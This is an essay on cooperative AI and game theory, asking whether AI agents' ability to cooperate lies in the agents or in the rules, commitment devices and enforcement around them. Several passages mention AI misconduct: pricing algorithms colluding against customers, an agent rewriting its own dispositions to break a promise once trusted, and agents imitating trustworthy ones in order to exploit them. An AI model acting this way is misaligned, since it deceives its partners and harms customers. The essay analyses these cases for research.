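# Is cooperative competence a property of agents or of the game they face?

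## What is being asked, and which ideas does the question rest on?

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems, and the people for whom they act, can reach outcomes that leave all of them better off. It takes most of its vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers in the field use "cooperative competence" to mean, roughly, whatever enables agents to reach such outcomes. It is not obvious whether that competence belongs to the agents or to the rules under which they interact.

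Suppose two manufacturers use the same scarce component, and each has handed its purchasing to an AI agent, a language model with authority to negotiate and place orders. The agents agree that each firm will set aside part of its stock for the other to draw on if a delivery fails. Setting stock aside costs a firm money and helps only the other firm, so each firm would do best if the other kept the deal and it broke the deal itself. A year later, both firms still hold the agreed reserves.

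The deal may have held because both agents are good cooperators, which understood what the other firm needed, gave their word and would have kept it anywhere. Or it may have held because the trading platform had taken a deposit from each firm, to be forfeited on a breach, in which case two unscrupulous agents would also have kept the deal. The order records look the same either way. The two explanations predict different behavior only when something changes, for instance when the agents move to a platform that takes no deposits.

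According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart already uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, and Boeing and BP use comparable services. AI agents have also represented both sides in a small real market. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade on behalf of 69 employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. It is hard to tell how much of this outcome was due to the agents, because Anthropic had promised participants beforehand that the exchanges would go ahead, the traders were colleagues, and nobody had tried to make the market adversarial.

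### Games, and one game in particular

A game in the technical sense consists of players, the actions available to each, the information each has when choosing, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about, including things other than money.

The agreement about reserves can be modeled as a simple game. Each firm starts with 1. Setting stock aside ("cooperating") lowers a firm's payoff by 1 and raises the other firm's by 2. Not doing so ("defecting") changes neither payoff. The agents choose once, at the same time. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff of the agent choosing the row.

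| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to test language models. If the other agent cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If the other agent defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting yields more whatever the other agent does, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating.

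Dominance is enough to solve this game, but in many games no action dominates, so theorists use the more general idea of a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If both agents cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by switching. If only one cooperates, that agent can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by switching. If both defect, an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. Games in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all would be better off if all cooperated, are called social dilemmas.

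One way for the agents to escape the dilemma is to care about each other's payoffs. Suppose an agent values each unit of the other firm's payoff as *w* units of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating then yields 2 + 2*w* and defecting yields 3. Against a defector, cooperating yields 3*w* and defecting yields 1 + *w*. Cooperating is better in both cases once *w* exceeds one half, so the agent no longer faces a dilemma.

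Two agents can want nearly the same outcome and still achieve almost none of it. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that jointly provide a service, whose overall quality is the lower of the qualities they each supply. Each agent values the overall quality, on a scale from 0 to 7, and the one supplying the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4, which they split if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The other agent then gains by dropping to 5, and so on, until both supply a quality of 0 and get 2 each, which is the only equilibrium. On a finer scale, the bonus can be negligible relative to the quality, and the same undercutting still occurs.

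The base game is the table of payoffs before anything is added. The modified game is the base game plus a device, usually for commitment, communication or enforcement.

Commitment means binding oneself now to a later action, by removing the alternatives or making them worse. A couple commit to a wedding hall by paying a non-refundable deposit. Communication means passing on information that bears on what others should do, as when someone texts a flatmate that the milk has run out. Enforcement means attaching a consequence to a breach, as when a landlord keeps the deposit of a tenant who has wrecked the kitchen.

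In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three do not work equally well. Messages that are free to send and bind no one, which economists call cheap talk, do not change the payoffs, so an agent that has announced it will cooperate still earns more by defecting. A fine of 2 on defecting changes the payoffs so that cooperating yields more: 2 rather than 1 against a cooperator, and 0 rather than −1 against a defector.

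### Where the question arises in cooperative AI

The most complete overview of the field is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda written mostly at the AI company DeepMind. According to GovAI's web summary of the same title, the agenda led to the creation of a $15 million foundation for work on these problems. Dafoe and his co-authors leave researchers in AI alignment to work out what agents ought to want. They take preferences as given and ask what else agents need in order to cooperate.

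Dafoe and colleagues group cooperative capabilities under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Self-driving cars illustrate all four. A car has to predict that another driver is about to cut across (understanding) and warn the cars behind it of debris (communication). In heavy traffic, a driver may make room for a car only if that car can commit itself to moving on rather than staying in the lane (commitment). Everyone may gain from well-designed congestion charges, but no single car can introduce them (institutions). Dafoe and colleagues describe these capabilities as mostly cognitive skills of agents, but they also include properties of hardware and the capabilities of institutions. The distinction between agents' skills and institutions is sharper in 2025 lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, where Dafoe's co-author Kate Larson holds a post.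 The slides describe commitment as an "ability to make credible promises" and institutions as "social infrastructure".

So commitment is listed as a property of the agent, but that classification is uneasy because a commitment can also change the game the other agent faces. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the Prisoner's Dilemma is resolved if one player can make a conditional commitment, binding itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. In the table above, the other agent would then choose between mutual cooperation, which gives it 2, and mutual defection, which gives it 1. An unconditional commitment would not work, since the other agent's best reply to certain cooperation is to defect and collect 3.

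An agent can bind itself without anyone's help by moving first, sinking costs or destroying its own options. But these methods mostly yield unconditional commitments, and the paper calls one-sided conditional ones much harder to construct. The other devices it reviews are reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts and hardware, all of which it says depend on "some social infrastructure". The paper lists the conditional commitment that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma under both commitment and institutions, first as something a player makes and then as something society brings about by repeating the game, adding outside rewards or making the commitment binding. The classification therefore leaves open whether the power to make such a commitment belongs to the player or to society.

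The same paper also distinguishes two perspectives a researcher can take. Researchers can take the individual perspective and ask how a single agent can do better among others, usually by improving its skills, or take the planner perspective and ask how a whole population can do better, usually through work on policies and institutions. Dafoe and colleagues add in a footnote that these pairings can fail, since a planner may decide that the best policy is to raise "individual cooperative competence", and an individual may find that it most needs a new institution. The choice of perspective therefore cannot by itself settle whether competence is a property of agents or of the game.

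In the abstract of *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, a talk at the field's 2020 workshop, the political scientist James Fearon frames the division as one between game play and game design. Game play is the problem of reaching a good outcome with preferences and constraints as they are, which in practice means settling on a good equilibrium when there are several. Game design is the problem of changing the preferences or constraints so that agents choose better. Fearon finds it fairly clear how AI could help with game play and much less clear how it could help with design. Dafoe and colleagues report his conjecture that design is the harder and more important problem.

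This division is awkward to apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the base game has only one equilibrium, so skilful players have no better one to select. If two agents cooperate anyway, and not by mistake, then either their payoffs differ from those in the table or something has changed the game. This seems to make cooperation entirely a matter of game design, but that depends on what counts as a change to the game, and in particular on whether an agent's trustworthiness, or its willingness to let others inspect it, counts as one.

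### Four candidate answers

*Cooperative competence belongs to the agent.* On this view, some systems are better cooperators than others, as some people are, and they keep that ability across settings. Much practical work takes this approach. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, covers interventions on agents and "their inherent properties" and directs students to a list of such properties that developers might specify, test and train for.

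*Cooperative competence is a property of the game.* The neighbouring unit, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, teaches that reward systems, social norms, reputation and punishment "are not properties of individuals". *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives an extreme example, a system in which a checking program tests each action of an AI agent against a formal contract before carrying it out. A third party trusted by both sides can run the program. The check requires no proof about the agent's reasoning, so the contract's constraints hold for every agent, including malicious ones, and an agent's honesty makes no difference to whether it stays within them. Someone still has to write a contract that captures what the parties meant.

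Cooperative competence may be a relation between agents and the game they face. For example, contracts do little to help people cooperate unless the parties can draft them and a court will uphold them. If cooperation generally works like this, the question "how cooperative is this agent?" is incomplete unless it specifies the game. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, come close to this position. They treat cooperation as depending on how much agents want to cooperate and on their access to "capabilities or conditions" that enable it, such as means of communication, reputation systems and commitment devices. The quoted phrase puts abilities and circumstances in one category.

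The line between agent and game is a modelling choice, so the same device can be classified in different ways. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models playing a trading game negotiate contracts, and the software enforces the terms at the end. The paper describes such a contract as shaping incentives while leaving the underlying dynamics of the game unchanged. Tewolde and colleagues treat a contract as a change to the payoffs, and so as a modification of the game. Neither description is wrong. Who counts as a player can also vary. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that when programs can read each other's code before acting, the people who submit the programs can be treated as the players, which makes each program a move rather than an agent. Perrault and Wilder grant that giving agents a reputation system or a message channel can be seen as imposing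 a payoff structure. They still distinguish such mechanisms from payoff structures because agents may use or ignore the mechanisms, and because the distinction is useful in designing experiments.

### What turns on the answer

The two manufacturers' immediate problem is predicting whether the agents will cooperate on the next platform. A year of kept agreements on one platform is good evidence about the next if the agents themselves were the reason, but poor evidence if the deposits were. Perrault and Wilder give a similar example with copies of a single model. An agent that helps its copy because it cares about the group should keep helping when their rewards conflict, while one that helps because they happen to share goals should stop. Until then, the two kinds of agent may behave identically. The cause also matters to developers, who can look for the part of training that produced a particular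 mechanism more easily than for the source of "cooperative behaviour" in general.

The choice of remedy also depends on the diagnosis. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested ten copies of a model in an environment without any dilemma. Each copy held information that others needed, sending it cost nothing, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers then automated each half of the exchange in turn. When software answered all requests and o3 only had to ask for information and submit finished tasks, it reached 95%. When software made the requests and o3 had to decide whether to answer, it reached 15%. The model could do the work but was not passing on the information. Small payments for sharing helped models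 with this fault, while models that did the task itself badly gained from explicit instructions about when to ask, send and submit. Changing the payoffs thus helped with unwillingness, which is some reason not to assume that a fault in the agent must be fixed by changing the agent.

Testing raises the same difficulty. Tewolde and colleagues intend their benchmark to help developers measure how well agents reason about cooperation, and to help designers of markets and protocols see which mechanisms work. A high score under enforceable contracts might result from the model's reasoning or from the contracts, and a company choosing a model to buy needs to know which.

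The question also matters to regulators, because cooperation is not always desirable. Dafoe and colleagues warn that pricing algorithms may come to collude at the expense of customers. If the ability to collude belongs to the agents, they take it into every market they enter, and a regulator would have to examine how developers train them. If it depends on the rules instead, the regulator can leave the agents alone and remove the means of colluding, for example by making such agreements unenforceable.

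## Why does game theory count the power to commit as part of the game?

Game theorists treat an agent's power to bind itself by giving its word as part of the game, just like the deposit that a trading platform takes from two manufacturers, even though that power looks more like a fact about the agent. If giving its word really does bind an agent, a description of the game that omits this option is incomplete. The same goes for any chance to talk beforehand or to act on a shared signal. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2005), in *Trees and Extensive Forms*, accordingly define non-cooperative game theory, the branch that works with Nash equilibrium, as "the theory of games with complete rules".

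### From an umpire to complete rules

The name "non-cooperative" comes from the mathematician John Nash and is misleading, since players in such games may well cooperate. In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), Nash assumed that each player acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. In what he called a cooperative game, players can talk and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces the coalitions' agreements. The umpire is not a player, and Nash simply assumed that agreements hold.

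Nash also suggested replacing that assumption with a model of the negotiation itself, in which each step is a move in a larger non-cooperative game. The hard part is finding a convincing model.

Theorists later revised Nash's distinction between cooperative and non-cooperative games. Akira Okada (岡田, 1989) explains why in *非協力ゲーム理論の最近の展開*, a Japanese survey of non-cooperative theory. By the 1970s, theorists had a well-developed account of the extensive form, a tree that records who can move when, what each player knows at each move and what everyone gets at the end. Such a tree can include messages as moves, so the absence of communication no longer distinguished non-cooperative games from cooperative ones. The remaining difference was whether agreements were binding. Okada reports that the most widely accepted definition came from a 1988 book by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard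 Selten, who call a game non-cooperative if its players can make no binding agreements except those written explicitly into the tree.

This definition excludes very little. According to the abstract of Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, any cooperative game can be remodelled as a non-cooperative bargaining game. Okada accordingly treats the difference between cooperative and non-cooperative games as one of method. Two analysts can model the same contract between two firms differently. One may take the contract as given and ask how the firms will divide the gains, while the other includes the signing and the penalty for breach in the game tree and asks whether the firms will sign at all.

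An analyst who leaves the players' means of communication out of the game can also miss outcomes that they can reach. In a correlated equilibrium, each player acts on a signal related to the others' signals, as drivers do at a traffic light, and none gains by ignoring its own. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, cite a result that when at least four players can exchange private, non-binding messages before the game, every correlated equilibrium of the original game corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of the game that includes the messages.

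### Moves that change the game

The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed how commitment changes a game. In one of his examples, a man with a gun and six bullets holds up twenty others. They can overpower him if they are willing to lose six men and can agree on which six. They can defeat him without loss if they can visibly commit to attacking. But if he understands only a foreign language, he cannot understand their threat, and if he can threaten to shoot any two who talk to each other, they cannot agree on one. The twenty men are equally brave and clever in every version, but their ability to communicate and commit themselves varies.

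Schelling (1960) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that commitments "irreversibly change the game itself" by altering the payoffs, the order of choices or what the players know. A buyer who makes a final offer, under a heavy penalty for changing it, turns open-ended haggling into a two-move game in which the seller can only accept or refuse the price. The buyer has in effect gained the right to move first. A threat instead commits a player to a reaction, and so to a way of moving second. Schelling holds that a threat with no commitment behind it, real or apparent, has only the power of suggestion. He argues that a player's ability to make commitments depends on the channels of communication and on whether the player can find a way to enforce the commitment against itself.

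### The Prisoner's Dilemma with an opening move

In a modified version of the game, one of the two purchasing agents, Row, can bind itself before either acts. The other, Column, sees whether and how Row has done so. For example, Row could leave its stock with a warehouse, with orders to reserve it for Column if and only if Column's stock arrives. This game has four branches. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff.

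| Row's opening move | If Column cooperates | If Column defects | Column's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds itself to cooperate if and only if Column does | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Cooperate |
| Binds itself to cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | Defect |
| Binds itself to defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | Defect |
| Does not bind itself, and so defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | Defect |

In the first branch, Row makes the conditional commitment, which Dafoe and colleagues propose as a way out of the dilemma. In the second, it makes the unconditional commitment, which Column would exploit. The third and fourth branches have the same payoffs because an agent that remains free in the base game will defect anyway. Row can therefore expect 2, 0, 1 or 1, so it picks the conditional commitment. Both agents get 2, although neither has come to care about the other and the base game's payoffs are unchanged.

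The commitment works only if Column can see it. Suppose Row could commit only in secret. If Column cooperated, Row would get 3 by defecting and 2 by committing, so Row would defect. Column can work this out, so it defects too.

Row's action also has to depend on Column's, which is impossible in the base game because the agents choose at the same time. A fine that Row pays for defecting against a cooperator can replace the outright commitment, but only if Row acts after seeing what Column has done. Any fine above 1 is then enough, because betraying a cooperator gains Row exactly 1. Row needs no fine to make it defect against a defector, since it already prefers to, and Schelling would call that half of the commitment a warning rather than a threat. If the two agents still act simultaneously, the fine doesn't produce cooperation, because Column pays no fine and defecting still dominates for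 it. A device that makes cooperation possible therefore has to supply both a promise and a way for Row's action to follow Column's.

Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Sequential Commitment Games*, analyse a version in which the agents act in turn. Two parties in a coalition vote on two laws, each of which needs both parties' support. Each party strongly wants a different law to pass and slightly prefers that the other fail. Without commitment, both laws fail. Suppose the party that votes second can commit beforehand to supporting its partner's law if the partner supports its own. The first party then gets a payoff of 3 if it supports the second party's law and 1 if it doesn't, so both laws pass. The voting order already lets the second party's vote depend on the first's, so the parties lack only a way to make the promise binding.

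The outcome also depends on the rules for making commitments. In the voting game, Arieli and colleagues find that cooperation is the only outcome if the coalition's head asks for the commitments one at a time, whichever comes first. If the parties commit simultaneously, a second equilibrium remains in which both laws fail.

In another of their games, the first player picks a branch and the second player picks an outcome on it. One branch leads to (1, 4) or (3, 3), the other to (0, 0) or (2, 2). If the first player has to commit first, it picks the second branch because it might get only 1 on the other. They end up at (2, 2), although both would prefer (3, 3). If the second player commits first, it can promise (0, 0) on the second branch and (1, 4) on the first, and get 4. The players have the same power to commit in both cases, and only the order differs. For two-player games of this kind,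 Arieli and colleagues prove that asking for commitments from the end of each branch backwards always yields an outcome on which the players could not both improve. For four players, they construct a game in which no order of asking guarantees this.

### Giving up options before play

Some commitment games allow only unconditional commitments. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) study games with two stages. First, both players simultaneously rule out some of their own actions, and then they play the original game with the remaining actions. A firm restricts itself in a similar way when it fixes its capacity, as does a candidate who promises not to raise taxes by more than a certain percentage. In the model, going back on a restriction is impossible or too damaging to consider.

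Bade and colleagues assume that actions lie on a continuous scale, as tax rates do. Players can always reach the equilibria of the original game and the outcomes that would arise if one player moved first, and they can often reach others. Both players sometimes gain, but except in special cases the outcomes are still inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would be better for both. Letting the players restrict themselves step by step over several rounds doesn't change which outcomes they can reach.

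Their theorems do not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only two actions per player, but the same procedure is easy to work through by hand. An agent that keeps the option of defecting will defect, since defecting dominates. Ruling out defection therefore amounts to choosing cooperation, and any other first-stage choice amounts to choosing defection. The first stage then has the same payoffs as the base game, so both agents defect. Each agent can restrict its own actions, but neither can gain by doing so, because neither can make its restriction depend on what the other does.

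### What goes wrong without the rule

One reason to insist on complete rules is that predictions otherwise depend on unstated powers. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) defines non-cooperative games as those with no external mechanism for enforcing agreements or commitments. Without such a mechanism, a theory of how to play can recommend only strategies that no player would want to abandon, and hence a Nash equilibrium. This inference fails without the assumption. One analyst could predict mutual defection and another mutual cooperation from the same payoff table, simply because the second had tacitly assumed that Row could use a warehouse.

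The payoffs have to be complete too, as Beckmann (2005) argues in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*. Suppose each of our agents minds betraying a cooperator as much as it would mind losing 1.5. Betraying a cooperator is then worth 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual defection. An observer who knew only the money at stake would report that the agents had cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma, when they were playing a different game in which self-interest can lead a player to cooperate.

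Few real interactions have complete rules. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger compare the idea of complete rules to the perfect vacuum in physics, which is equally unrealistic but still serves as a benchmark. Their aim is to study purely individual decisions with no outside intervention. According to Okada, we can also use a model of the bargaining to work out under what conditions the parties would reach an agreement, as well as what they would get from it.

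### Does the rule define competence away?

If the rules include every power a player has and the payoffs include everything the player cares about, the player's only remaining trait is rationality. Two rational players with the same preferences and options will then do equally well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without the opening move, so neither can be the better cooperator. This is suspicious because theorists seem to have ruled out competence as a property of agents by their choice of notation.

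Hillas and Kohlberg quote the economist Douglas Bernheim on what a player may believe about its opponents. Bernheim held that the only substantive information in a purely strategic setting is the features of the game, and that "dispositions" picked up at, say, the same school are at best "extra-rational". The philosopher David Gauthier tried instead to make a disposition to cooperate part of rationality, but Beckmann finds the attempt incompatible with orthodox game theory.

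Hillas and Kohlberg reject Bernheim's argument as applied to those beliefs, and their example also limits the objection. Two players each get 9 if both take a risky option and 8 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 7. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, so the rules and the players' rationality together do not determine which one will occur. That depends on how players of this kind tend to approach such games, and a group that tends to coordinate on the risky option will do better than one that does not. Complete rules therefore leave some room for differences between agents, at least in games with several equilibria, unlike the base Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one.

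More generally, the rule requires the analyst only to list the power to commit among a player's moves, not to explain how the player got it. Schelling quotes a nineteenth-century history of India on the Bhats and Charans, revered bards who guarded treasure on the road and guaranteed agreements between chiefs. If a robber approached or a chief broke his word, the bard threatened to wound himself and, if that failed, to kill himself. The fear of being responsible for a bard's blood was usually enough to deter them. A game theorist would list this threat as a move available to bards but not to merchants. The history attributes the bards' power to their resolve and the sanctity of their character, and other people had to recognise that sanctity.

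The reply does not apply to skill in using a power, because the theory assumes that a rational player finds every profitable move open to it. A real agent might have the warehouse available and never think of using it. But the game tree does represent the power itself. If Row can bind itself and Column cannot, the tree includes that difference between the two agents and shows its value, since the opening move raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 2.

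The value is the same wherever the power to commit comes from. Row may be able to bind itself because a warehouse will carry out its orders, or because its developers built it to keep conditional promises and Column can verify this. The four branches and their payoffs are the same in both cases. If Row were moved to a platform without a warehouse, it would keep its opening move only in the second case, and only if its new partners could also verify that it was built to keep such promises.

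## Can the power to commit lie in the agent itself?

An agent that keeps its conditional promises by nature can do without a warehouse, as long as its partners can tell that it keeps them. Philosophers debated such agents long before anyone could build one. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier claims that self-interest alone gives an agent reason to become trustworthy, even if it will play each partner only once and nobody will enforce the deal. If he is right, at least one kind of commitment looks like a capability of the agent.

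### A disposition that others can recognise

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser chooses whichever action gives it the highest payoff at the time, so it always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with partners it recognises as constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. It values the payoffs in the table just as a straightforward maximiser does, so it isn't altruistic, and it tries to avoid being exploited.

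Suppose that all players can see each other's dispositions. Two constrained maximisers cooperate and get 2 each. In any other pairing, both agents defect and get 1. The constrained maximiser therefore never does worse than the straightforward one and sometimes does better. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, traces the gain to the agent's opportunities rather than its choices. It would earn more by defecting against a cooperator, but no one cooperates with an agent that would defect. McClennen also points out that if the two kinds of agent play the same partner a fixed number of times, both may reciprocate cooperation in the early rounds, but only the constrained maximiser will still cooperate in the last one, if it expects its partner to be of the same kind.

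Gauthier does not rest the case on perfect visibility. He supposes that agents are "translucent", meaning that others can read them better than chance but make mistakes. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a constrained maximiser takes a straightforward one for its own kind and gets exploited. Without any cooperation, everyone gets 1. A constrained maximiser gains 1 over that baseline when it meets and recognises another, and loses 1 when a straightforward maximiser fools it. A straightforward maximiser gains 2 whenever it fools someone. The average payoffs are:

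- constrained maximiser: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2*rq*

The first exceeds the second when

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward maximisers only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise each other (*p*) as to fall for an impostor (*q*). The ratio must exceed about 2.1 if nine in ten are constrained maximisers, and 11 if only one in ten are. With an even split, *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, constrained maximisers have an average payoff of 1.35 and straightforward ones 1.2. If *q* rises to 0.4, the averages become 1.25 and 1.4, so constrained maximisers do worse.

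The inequality also requires *r* to exceed *q*/(*p* − *q*), which is about 29% when *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2. An agent that judges character well would gain in a population where *r* is above that threshold and lose in one where it is below.

*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, which can happen when one constrained maximiser recognises the other but is not recognised in return. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, this does not change the average gain. If each recognises the other independently with probability *p*, each gives up 1 with probability *p* and receives 2 with probability *p*, so the average gain is still *p*.

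In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson turned such dispositions into computer programs that could inspect each other's principles. One, the conditional cooperator, cooperates with any partner that will cooperate with it. Another, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only with partners whose cooperation depends on its own. Against a program that cooperates with everybody, the conditional cooperator gets 2, while the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 3. So even if visible dispositions do help agents do better, the most successful one may be less decent than Gauthier hoped.

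People do not have inspectable source code, but the economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* that emotions can serve a similar purpose. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason not to cheat even when nobody would find out, and involuntary signs such as blushing help others guess who would feel guilty. Like the dislike of betrayal in Beckmann's argument, guilt can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. But an agent that cooperates with a defector still gets 0, so guilt helps only if each agent can tell that the other feels it too. Binmore (2006) notes in *Why do people cooperate?* that Charles Darwin considered at length the idea that people can reliably signal their dispositions this way, and rejected it.

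### Has the game changed?

Binmore, a game theorist, rejects it too, and calls the mistake the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. The objection, which goes back to his 1994 book *Playing Fair*, is that Gauthier's argument needs dispositions that others can see before play and that their owners cannot drop afterwards. The Prisoner's Dilemma provides neither. An analyst who wants complete rules has to write both in, and the players then choose between dispositions rather than actions. With full visibility, the new table looks like this:

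| | Other is constrained | Other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Straightforward** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Nobody can cheat a cooperator in this table, so it is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. The disposition must be both fixed and visible to have this effect. A partner cannot respond to a fixed disposition it cannot see, just as Column could not respond to Row's secret commitment. If the disposition is visible but easy to drop, Row can display it, wait for Column to settle on cooperating, and then defect.

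The rules of the game can also provide what the argument needs. McClennen describes a version of the dilemma in which both players announce a choice, either may revise it after seeing the other's, and a referee carries out the choices once neither player wants to change. If one player announces defection, a cooperating opponent will switch to defection too. Straightforward maximisers therefore cooperate under these rules without any special disposition.

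Binmore observes that any newspaper contains plenty of successful deceit, which counts against the idea that real dispositions are visible. His laboratory evidence bears more on whether they are fixed. Somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma, but after ten or so rounds against changing opponents, play is close to the equilibrium of mutual defection. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed disposition to cooperate with everyone. It is weaker evidence against Gauthier, because a constrained maximiser should also defect against a series of strangers whose dispositions it cannot see.

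In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) finds two incompatible accounts of the disposition in Gauthier's book. On the first, it is a permanent mechanism, such as a hard-wired trait or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate whatever it prefers at the time. The agent then has a built-in commitment device, and MacIntosh doubts that its cooperation is either voluntary or rational. On the second, the agent has acquired a new preference for cooperating with those who share that preference, strong enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. Cooperation is then voluntary, but the agent is simply maximising without constraint, and the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma no longer reflect its preferences. MacIntosh thinks the second account fits the book better.

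A game theorist can model Gauthier's agent as having either an extra move or different payoffs. I think Binmore's objection is correct about the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does not imply that the power to commit lies outside the agent, since a built-in mechanism and an acquired preference both stay with the agent wherever it goes.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit attacks a different step, Gauthier's claim that if a disposition is good for an agent to have, acting on it is rational. Parfit borrows a case from Schelling in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can no longer coerce him and gives up. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is very hard to believe that burning the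 manuscripts was.

Gauthier replied by narrowing the principle so that an agent need not stick to a disposition once it has reason to think that acquiring the disposition made its life go worse. Parfit answers that a disposition may have saved someone's life last year and be about to kill them now. If Gauthier narrows the principle further, to dispositions that benefit the agent at the time of acting, it no longer covers the case he cares about most. Being trustworthy benefits the agent while it negotiates, but once the partner has delivered, the agent would do better to lose the disposition for just long enough to break its promise.

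Parfit accepts that becoming trustworthy can be rational, so this dispute is largely about whether to call the later act rational too. A purchasing agent that cannot help keeping its deals will keep them whatever philosophers call it. The point about timing matters more in practice, because an agent that can rewrite its own dispositions has a motive to do so after it wins its partner's trust and before it acts.

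Another problem is how agents come to have the disposition. Sobel (1987), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, points out that Gauthier's chooser takes everyone else's disposition as fixed, and asks what happens if the others' dispositions depend on its own. Franssen concludes that the argument works for a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers, but that two rational actors would both choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions. Part of the difficulty, by the arithmetic above, is that whenever *q* is above zero, the best reply to a straightforward maximiser is to be one too, so a pair of them can stay stuck at 1 each. At *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2, an agent does better by choosing constraint only if its partner is more than 29% likely to choose it too. That threshold is modest, but nothing in the game gives the agent a reason to believe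 its partner meets it.

Franssen's single actor is a plausible case for AI, though. A developer that releases a purchasing agent into a market full of agents already in use is in much the same position, at least until the other developers respond.

### Whose property is readability?

Whatever keeps an agent's disposition fixed can plausibly lie in the agent, but it is less clear that whatever makes the disposition visible does too. In Parfit's robbery, the drug protects the family only because the robber knows that the man has taken it. Parfit suggests that the robber might know this from a characteristic look the drug produces in the eyes, or from watching the man drink it. Only the look is a property of the man, since a clear view of the glass depends on the setting. Either way, the robber also has to know what the drug does, and that knowledge lies in the observer.

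*p* depends on the same three contributions. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other more often if they show their dispositions clearly, judge others well, and meet in a setting that conveys the evidence. An order form conveys less than a long conversation. *q* also depends on the impostors. When *q* rose from 0.2 to 0.4 in the example, the constrained maximiser's average payoff fell from 1.35 to 1.25, and the whole change could have come from straightforward maximisers getting better at imitating constrained ones. A developer can make its own agent easier to inspect and better at judging others, but it cannot control how well other people's agents lie.

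How readable an agent's disposition is therefore depends on the setting as well as the agent, even when the disposition itself is a trait. If our two manufacturers' agents are constrained maximisers and move to a platform that hides who is trading, they will start to defect. An observer might wrongly conclude that the old platform alone had produced their cooperation, or that the agents had become less trustworthy.

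### Cooperating with someone who thinks alike

Gauthier's agent looks for a particular trait in its partner. Another argument for cooperating without outside help, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, requires only that the two agents reason alike. If two players face the same problem and think the same way, they will reach the same answer, so it can't happen that only one cooperates. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so each should cooperate.

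*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) connects this reasoning with evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it should expect to happen given that it takes that action. Choosing to cooperate is strong evidence that an exact copy is cooperating too. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects, which don't include the copy's choice, so a causal reasoner defects even against a perfect copy.

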